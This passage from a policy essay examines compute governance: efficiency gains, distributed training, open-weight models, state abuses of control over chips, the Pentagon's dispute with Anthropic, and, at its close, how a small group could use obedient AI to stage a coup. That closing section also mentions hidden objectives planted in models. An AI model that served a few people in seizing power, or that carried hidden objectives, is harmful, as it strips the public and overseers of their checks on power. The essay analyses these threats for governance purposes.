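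Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of "A Rosetta Stone", objected in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the result depended on two inefficient models. He withdrew the objection after the author removed both and still got a median of 16. Shah continued to think the method overstates progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. But he agreed that 3 was too low, and his own forecast for the next year implied a gain of about 13 times.

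Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests, but it was more expensive to use because it wrote much longer answers. Some of the apparent gain in training efficiency therefore comes from shifting work from training to inference.

MIRI's figures describe how fast others catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. This is the rate that matters to an authority that wants to keep a particular capability rare. Catching up is easier than leading because a latecomer knows the goal is possible and can train on a stronger model's output, so the rate would probably fall if an authority stopped the leaders from advancing.

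### One run across many sites

Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips must exchange results constantly. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After every step, the groups send each other their proposed updates to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Distributed training splits one run across several sites, and the connections between sites are far slower. Exchanging all the updates for DeepSeek's V3 model at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed, would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

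Developers solve this by communicating less. In DiLoCo, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before it exchanges changes to the model with the others, so it sends about a 500th as much data, with only a small loss of quality. Sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded them to two bits each, and saved most of the remainder for later rounds. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller.

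Another approach splits the model itself, so that each machine holds only a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next. This lets owners of small machines take part. *Agora* (2026) used it to train Pluralis-8B over 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, which could join or leave at any time. The run got 63% as much training from its pooled compute as a cluster of H100s would have. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports that his company's run reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre, though the company stopped it after two days to save money.

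The table compares these runs with an earlier one by the company Nous Research. The compute estimates use the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 20 groups, each with eight Nvidia B200s |
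| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 older Nvidia chips in five US data centres |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly consumer |

Covenant-72B, the largest of them, used about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6% for a model of similar size that Meta released in 2023. In *ImportAI 449*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) thought people would have enjoyed using it in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now. Consilience scored 24.2% in the same comparison, about the same as guessing on a test with four choices per question, so a large distributed run doesn't guarantee a good model.

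At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. It thought slow connections were solvable and the main obstacle was gathering enough chips. The largest active network had about a 300th of the throughput of a frontier data centre. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, which simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Distributed runs had been growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs 5-fold, so distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade. Splitting a run across eight sites instead of one also wastes about a third of the compute, and by extrapolation a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run at one.

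But distributed training runs can get around a fixed compute limit without reaching the frontier. After three years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, the capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would take slightly less compute than Covenant-72B used.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes volunteer projects like these from large companies that spread a training run across their own clusters. Google may be one such company. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the system trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions without a loss of quality. Such companies remain easy to regulate because a government knows who they are and where their clusters are.

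A state that wanted to cheat could use the same techniques to stay under a limit on the size of each site. If splitting the work between sites didn't reduce efficiency, 39 data centres with 757 H100s each, just under the limit in the American rule on rented chips, could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. With the lost efficiency, the state would need closer to 90. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would make this much harder. Even a single Covenant-72B participant would exceed it, since eight B200s are more powerful than 16 H100s. Inspectors would still have to discover whether a consumer graphics card, which is under the limit, belonged to a network.

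### Models that need no large run

Limits on training also don't affect models that already exist. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the parameters, and after that no government can recall the copies. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap in capability was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

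The four-month estimate may be too short. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by subject, and an October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. A government that learnt of a dangerous capability when it first appeared in a closed model would thus have perhaps four to eight months before anyone could download a model with a similar capability.

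Control of compute could lengthen that period. The best open-weight models come from companies with large clusters, and a government that licensed those clusters could forbid the release of model weights. The ban would have to cover the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models. The government would also have to deal with distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one and so gets some of the benefit of a very large training run without performing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses the Chinese company MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose.

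Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown. That is a millionth of the main threshold in Biden's order and a thousandth of its stricter threshold for biological data. At 40% of its peak speed, one H100 could do that training in three days. AlphaFold is mainly useful to medicine, but a model that predicted how viruses infect people might help someone design a weapon, and if it were of similar size, no limit on large training runs would cover it.

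Running a trained model gets cheaper too. MIRI's analysis cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and an experiment in which language models developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each. A criminal with a capable model's parameters may therefore need very little compute to do harm, although running a million copies at once would still take a great many chips.

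### Why the largest owners may stay ahead

This suggests that control of chips becomes less valuable over time, but Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that better algorithms also help the people with the most chips. They distinguish between an access effect, where rising efficiency makes a given capability affordable to more people, and a performance effect, where it lets a given amount of compute produce a more capable model.

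A government that controls chips could keep the most capable AI systems to itself, even though others would eventually match any particular capability it has. Suppose the government can use 10^26 FLOP on a model, a small company can use 10^24, and efficiency improves sixfold each year for both. After about two years and seven months, the company can build what the government can build today. By then, the government can build what would take 10^28 FLOP today, so it is still ahead by a factor of 100.

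The formula of Ho and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much that lead is worth. A hundredfold advantage in compute adds 0.168 × ln(100), or 0.77, to a model's capability score. Frontier models have been gaining about 0.55 a year, so the government would be about 17 months ahead. The United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China in total. If it put seven times as much into its best model, its lead would be about seven months. It could also run seven times as many copies of a model that needed the same compute per copy, which might matter more in a contest between states than the difference in quality.

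In practice, the lead could grow, because large developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep more of their discoveries secret. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. The lead could also stop mattering if a capability has a ceiling. Classifiers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so an owner of more compute gains nothing from a better one. If a fairly modest model were enough to design a deadly pathogen, the holder of a superior model might still fail to find a cure. In computer security, the leader has a better chance of defending itself, because it can find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models find them.

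This argument is more reassuring for a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals than for an authority that wants nobody to build superintelligence. The government can let older capabilities spread and use its compute to build better models. The authority has to leave its own compute partly idle while everyone else's gets more useful, so the performance effect doesn't give it a growing lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown accept that an extended pause would need strict worldwide oversight of compute, and that even this might fail.

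The performance effect could keep one government's models far ahead of everyone else's, which is bad news for critics who worry about concentrated power.

### Let capabilities spread or lower the limit

An authority that keeps its limit at 10^26 FLOP allows a more capable model each year. With sixfold gains each year, a training run just under the limit would in three years match one that takes about 2 × 10^28 FLOP today. If the authority chose the limit because models above it seemed too dangerous, it would then be permitting models as capable as the ones it meant to prevent.

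It could instead lower the limit to keep the permitted capability constant, but then it would have to watch far more places. The world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents could fill at most about 580 clusters of 29,000 H100s, the size that reaches 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. After three years of sixfold annual gains, the limit would have to fall to about 135 H100s per cluster. Today's stock could fill over 120,000 clusters of that size, and if the stock kept growing 2.5 times a year, it could fill about 2 million by then. Most chips would probably still be in large data centres with few owners, but universities, hospitals and small companies would also own clusters above the limit.

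The limit would reach MIRI's 16 H100s after about four years and a single H100 after nearly six. About a year later, it would reach a good gaming computer, which has perhaps a sixth of an H100's processing power. Reaching 16 H100s would take almost seven years at threefold gains and under three at sixteenfold gains. These dates assume that the trend continues and that a small machine's memory would be no obstacle, so the limit may never reach a gaming computer. *Is a pause enforceable* raises the possibility that every such policy has a breakdown point, at which training runs are too small for anyone to enforce the rule. Long before governments were inspecting gaming computers, monitoring would intrude on many people who had no interest in building frontier models.

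A third option is to slow the efficiency gains. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, and might require governments to restrict research. These restrictions would be harder to enforce than limits on hardware because ideas are easy to copy.

Controlling compute might itself slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents a review that found the largest past algorithmic advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. If that remains true, a ban on large experiments would slow the progress that undermines the ban, and the sixfold rate would be too pessimistic. The danger is that AI systems could take over the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop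 in which AI improves its own software so quickly that limits on hardware hardly matter. An authority would have the best chance of preventing this if it also limited how much compute AI systems could use for research.

Pilz, Heim and Brown propose using the delay to prepare for capabilities that will spread anyway. Developers could tell governments about a dangerous capability as soon as they found it, and governments could then restrict the other things a criminal would need to exploit it. For a biological weapon, that might mean controlling laboratory equipment and checking orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would work however little compute the buyer had used.

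## What harm could a state do with compute, short of seizing power?

An authority that kept lowering its limit on compute would end up making decisions about hospitals, universities and small companies. It could do them a good deal of harm without a coup, often without breaking any law, and sometimes without bad motives.

### Deciding who gets the chips

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that planners allocate resources badly because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is local and soon out of date. Prices let people act on that knowledge without anyone collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, though few of them know why. The market for rented AI chips works similarly. When the hourly price of an H100 goes up, a company with a trivial job postpones it and a company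 with an urgent one pays the higher price. An official who rationed chips would have to choose among applicants who all said their work was urgent.

The official might also overlook the most important applicant. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two of Nvidia's gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current boom in AI. Most experts in computer vision had little interest in neural networks at the time, so a committee of them might well have turned the three researchers down.

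Governments have made bad bets on AI hardware before. From 1982 to 1992, Japan's trade ministry spent about $400 million on "Fifth Generation" computers designed for logical reasoning. Ordinary workstations overtook them, and few people wanted the results.

James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) argues that officials tend to favour what they can count. German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce, which made timber easy to measure. The first crop did very well, but later ones yielded 20% to 30% less because the soil had deteriorated. FLOP are easy to count too, and an agency that judged projects by how many they used could neglect small experiments that find better algorithms.

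But governments have also made very good bets. Taiwan's government put up almost half the money to found TSMC in 1987, when private investors were reluctant. A government can also use prices, by fixing the total amount of compute and auctioning it, as the United States has done with radio frequencies since 1994. And market prices leave out the harm a dangerous model might do to people who had no part in buying or selling it. Hayek's argument is therefore much stronger against a state that allocates all compute than against one that forbids a few very large training runs.

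Even a narrow licensing scheme could be subject to capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. The agency would need people who understand large clusters, and most of them work for the companies that own those clusters. From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, and it did not let a single new company join the major carriers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable AI models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would leave a few companies with full access to powerful models and everyone else with whatever products those companies chose to sell. He preferred to regulate how people use AI.

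In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that even a partial public stake would draw officials into deciding which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and that taxes or general regulation could address the same concerns. But his alternative would leave the existing concentration of ownership in place, and a government that wanted more competition could reserve chips for newcomers. Regulatory capture can also be reversed, as it was when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated them.

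### Watching users and shutting out critics

To enforce a rule about how people use compute, an authority has to find out how they are using it. It could require cloud companies to identify their customers, record their computing jobs and hand over the records. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023), Thierer warned that worldwide control of AI would need very extensive surveillance. Sastry and colleagues also list loss of privacy and leaks of commercial secrets among the risks of compute governance.

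US officials have stretched such a power before. After the September 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency collected records of who called whom for a large share of American phone calls. A secret court approved the programme, and most Americans learnt of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. An appeals court found in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it, and Congress ended it that year. Records of what people ask chatbots would reveal far more than phone records do.

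Inspectors who only want to know whether a cluster is training a large model can avoid most of this, because comparing hashes lets them check the work without reading it. The authority could also exempt small users, though fewer would qualify if it kept lowering its limit.

Whoever allocates something that critics need can punish them by withholding it. From 1935 until about 1990, a company controlled by the Mexican state supplied nearly all of the country's newsprint. It could delay deliveries to a hostile newspaper or call in the paper's debts, but it rarely had to, because editors knew it could. An AI company that depended on the state for chips would be similarly vulnerable, as would a newspaper or political party that used AI for much of its work.

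Courts can limit this power. In 1972 India's Supreme Court struck down a rule that capped newspapers at ten pages, which the government had defended as a way to save imported paper. But that rule was published and applied to all newspapers, and an editor whose newsprint arrives late has a much harder case to prove.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed putting the Clipper chip, which had built-in government access, into telephones. The NSA had designed it to encrypt calls so that the police could understand them but eavesdroppers could not. Each chip had its own secret key. The government would split a copy of each key in two and give one half to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to the Treasury.

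At the start of a call, the two chips set up a temporary key for the conversation. Each also sent that key, encrypted with the chip's own secret key, along with a serial number and a checksum to prevent tampering. Police with legal authority would use the serial number to obtain both halves of the secret key, decrypt the temporary key and listen to the call.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around this in 1994. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values. A user could generate random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average. The chip would then encrypt the call as strongly as before, but the block would be useless to the police.

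Clipper had other problems. The algorithm was secret, so outsiders could not properly check it. Both key holders belonged to the executive branch, so splitting the keys gave limited protection against a president who wanted to abuse them. In a 1994 poll for Time and CNN, 80% of Americans opposed the scheme. Private buyers were free to refuse it, and hardly anyone outside the government bought the phones. Foreigners had even less reason to want them. By 1996 the administration had moved on to other proposals for access to keys.

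The Clipper episode does not show that the government would have abused its access, because it never got the chance. Outsiders can also exploit official access. A 1994 law required American phone companies to make their networks ready for wiretaps. In 2024, US officials announced that Chinese hackers had broken into several of those companies and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders.

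### A switch for AI chips

Some researchers want AI chips to stop working unless their owners have permission to use them. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers describe chips that need a renewable licence. An authority signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another. The authority could disable a smuggled chip without finding it, by refusing to renew its licence. The licence need not reveal anything about the owner's data.

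Shorter licences give the authority more control, but they also make an attack on the licensing system more damaging. Suppose licences last 30 days, renewals are spread evenly over the month, and everyone renews at the last moment. If an attack stopped all renewals for three days, a tenth of the chips would stop. If every chip in the world had such a licence, a tenth would be about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. With one-day licences, every chip would stop within a day. Owners could protect themselves by renewing early. The authority could also issue longer licences, but an owner who broke the rules just after renewing a 90-day licence could finish nine-tenths of a 100-day training run.

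A stolen signing key would let the thief license smuggled chips. Chips that could be switched off by a direct command would be more dangerous, because anyone who stole the key to that command could shut down other people's data centres at once. Expiring licences are therefore safer, but they would not protect an owner from an authority that refused to renew them.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that its H20 chip could be tracked or turned off remotely. Nvidia denied that it could, and its chief security officer, David Reber, cited Clipper in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) to argue that such features would help hackers. Nvidia would oppose them anyway because it wants to sell chips in China, but Blaze's discovery and the hacked phone companies support Reber's point.

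The market would give AI companies less protection than it gave phone users. People who disliked Clipper bought another phone or used free encryption software. A company that wants the best AI chips has very few suppliers. If the United States and its allies required a switch in every chip, most buyers would have to accept it, and the most likely alternative would be Huawei. An unpopular or badly designed scheme could therefore last much longer than Clipper did.

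Privately owned compute can also have a single point of failure. A serious flaw in Nvidia's software could already affect most of the world's AI chips. A shut-off system would add another, more tempting target. Requiring signatures from several bodies that do not answer to the same person could reduce the risk.

### Shares in Intel and a cut of exports

Even without controlling the world's compute, the US government has used its influence over chip companies to get money and shares. On 7 August 2025, President Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the American chipmaker Intel, resign over his investments in China. Fifteen days later, Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion, all of it from subsidies that Intel had been awarded but not yet received. Trump said that Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and ended up giving the country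 $10 billion.

The stake in Intel gives the government little formal control, since it has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Senator Sanders, who rarely agrees with Trump, supported the deal because he thought taxpayers should get something in return for their subsidies. But the government now owns part of a company whose competitors it regulates. There is good evidence that it used pressure to acquire the shares. The claim that it will favour Intel over those competitors is still a prediction.

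The government also began to charge for export licences. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. The administration raised its share to 25% for the more powerful H200. In January 2026 it imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to other countries, apparently so that it could collect the money as a tax on imports rather than exports.

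Taking a share of the revenue from chip sales to China gives the US government a reason to approve more of them, and the payment doesn't make a dangerous sale safer. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s to China, the government would receive $2.5 billion, more than ten times the 2026 budget of the bureau that enforces the export controls. Trump's officials argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, and that the public should share in the proceeds. An authority that earned money from licences for large training runs would likewise have a reason to approve more of them.

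### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest recent example of the US government punishing an AI company grew out of a contract dispute with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing laws had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

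According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic on 24 February 2026 until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

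Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though he gave some agencies six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could not have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

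Hegseth's announcement could have affected Anthropic's access to compute. Most of the chips Anthropic uses belong to Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the announcement would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The formal designation that Hegseth signed on 3 March was much narrower and kept Anthropic out of contracts for national security systems. In an earlier ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the government had never before applied this designation to an American company.

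Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the Pentagon's technology, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon could not look inside the model for hidden biases. He added that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations, had become hostile in the press and had questioned Claude's use in one operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to press articles Anthropic submitted to the court, that operation was the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

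Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a proper hearing. By then the government no longer disputed that Anthropic could not access or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin also pointed out that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

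Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged this in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They thought judicial interference in military procurement during a war would be a greater harm than one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

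On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law Lin had considered concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 Act covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, whatever the company's motives. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the Pentagon had reason to worry that such a model might fail in combat, and had acted because of the contract terms, not Anthropic's speech. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk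 being labelled a threat to national security.

The courts read the record differently. For example, the majority relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had described what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a minor problem with the commercial version of Claude that Anthropic promptly helped fix.

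Both rulings stand for now. Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures, while the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026: *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026: *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

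Nobody disputes that the government made these threats and carried some of them out, but the courts disagree about its motive. At least one business partner switched to a rival model for its government work, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic's claim that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue was a forecast by an interested party.

The effect on other companies is also mostly a prediction so far. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials warned the D.C. Circuit that the ruling would let any administration punish companies that fall out of favour, and would discourage developers from building safeguards. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that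 refused to send its staff into a war zone without protection could now count as a supply chain risk too.

### Whether a supplier should set the terms

The government's case rests on the principle, shared by many of its critics, that decisions about war belong to accountable officials. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. If the armed forces come to depend on a few models, the companies that make them could decide which lawful operations go ahead. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from a think tank close to Trump, defends this principle and argues that a supplier who can withhold or alter an essential technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Michael told the court that Anthropic had once suggested the Pentagon call it in real time to request an exception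 to its limits, an arrangement to which a commander would understandably object.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch. It may also justify keeping Claude out of weapons that other contractors build. But it is a poor reason to forbid those contractors to use Claude for unrelated work, as Hegseth's announcement did. What counts as "lawful" also depends on laws that Congress may not have updated, so a supplier's refusal can be a useful check on activities legislators never considered. A company could abuse that check as easily as a government could abuse its power, so Congress would ideally set the limits.

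The dispute is only indirect evidence about government control of compute. Governments normally have wide discretion when buying software for the armed forces, the country was about to go to war with Iran, and the case involved one administration and one company. Governments also have a reason not to destroy companies whose products they need. The government did not use the Defense Production Act in the end, and it kept discussing cooperation with Anthropic over Mythos, a newer model with strong cyber capabilities.

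Control of compute would weaken some of the protections that Anthropic had. Anthropic could keep operating for the 27 days before Lin's first ruling because most of its customers were private and its chips belonged to other companies. If the government had allocated those chips, it could have stopped the company's work within hours. It could also have done so without an announcement, by giving the chips to a higher-priority project. Lin inferred the government's motive largely from what Trump, Hegseth and Michael had written, and more discreet officials would have left much less evidence. A law on compute could require written reasons and a quick appeal, but judges would still have to be willing to question national security claims, and the two courts differed greatly on that.

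### The Super Intelligence Force

The newest federal body for AI has much weaker powers than those critics fear. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it will coordinate federal agencies and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the government should play. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

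According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force's charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a reporting duty would not let the government decide who may use compute. The Force's report will also cover civil liberties and the dangers of excessive regulation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacks authorisation from Congress, which also means that it has no new legal powers.

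Its membership may matter more than its powers. Hegseth is a member, and Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, is one of its three vice chairs. Officials who have already punished one AI company for refusing their terms will help advise the president on how much authority the government should have over all AI companies.

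## How could a small group use a dominant AI project to seize power?

A government that punishes an AI company can lose in court, and voters can remove its leaders. Some critics fear that a few people could use AI to escape both checks. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this argument in the most detail. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills that matter for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

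Nobody seizes or holds power alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI may become able to do their work. If governments and armies give it that work, and it obeys only a few leaders, those leaders will no longer need anyone else's cooperation. If nobody outside the group has comparable AI, perhaps nobody could stop them. Most of this argument's premises are still forecasts.

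| Premise | Observed or forecast |
|---|---|
| Rulers and plotters need many people who could refuse | Observed, although people often go along |
| AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and scientists | Mostly a forecast, though AI already does some office work and research |
| Governments and armies hand most of that work to AI | Forecast |
| The AI obeys a few people, openly or in secret | Forecast, though researchers have hidden simple objectives in models |
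| Nobody else has AI that could stop them | Forecast; a few companies own most AI compute, but they compete |

### The people a coup needs

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove a country's chief executive. It counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By this measure, *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports 245 successful coups between 1950 and 2024. *Coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts, so about half succeeded. These totals will change, because Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 and announced substantial revisions to their data.

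Coup attempts are rare, at about one per country every 25 years, and plotters presumably wait until they expect enough support. Powell and Thyne also leave out plots and rumours, because these are hard to verify and governments sometimes invent them. We therefore can't use their data to count the coups that never started because a general refused, and the 50% success rate is weak evidence that people seldom refuse.

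Coup attempts have often depended on people who did not plan them. Powell and Thyne observe that civilian politicians frequently begin a coup and the armed forces then decide whether it succeeds. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed in 1962 because he could not win enough support in the army.

Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts to explain how officers decide whether to join a coup. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else will do. An officer who cares only about ending up on the winning side should join if he thinks the coup has a 51% chance of success and oppose it if he thinks it has a 49% chance, whatever he thinks of the government. His fellow officers are making the same guess about him, so a small change in what they all believe can decide the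 outcome. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 illustrates this. The vice-president, the head of the KGB, the defence minister and five allies held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and declared a state of emergency. They formally commanded the army, the police and the secret service. They sent tanks into Moscow, but Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, climbed onto one to denounce them, and state television news showed him doing it. A few tank crews sided with him. Members of Alpha, a KGB special unit, were unwilling to storm the parliament building where he and his supporters had gathered. The defence minister withdrew the troops on the third day, so Powell and Thyne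 classify the coup as a failure.

These soldiers may have been moved more by conscience or more by fear of being blamed for a massacre, but the plotters needed their cooperation either way. Neither motive would have restrained autonomous weapons that followed every order from the defence minister. But weapons that obeyed only the lawful president would have been useless to the plotters, so the effect of AI depends on whose orders it follows.

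Civilians can stop a coup too. When right-wing troops occupied Berlin in March 1920 and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, a general strike cut off trains and electricity, senior civil servants would not take his orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days. A strike like that would be much less effective if AI could do the strikers' work.

Refusing an order can warn the public even when it doesn't prevent the act. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy, but the next official in line carried out the order. The public learned from the resignations that something was badly wrong, and Nixon left office ten months later. An AI system that carried out the same order would give no such warning unless someone had designed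 it to.

People can also reveal a plot. If a conspiracy needs 100 people and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Copies of one AI model that receive the same request will usually respond in the same way, so a hundred copies would not give a hundred independent chances of exposure. This could also work against a plotter, who could replace a few reluctant officers but would lose his whole AI workforce at once if the model refused.

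### AI that obeys an institution's leaders

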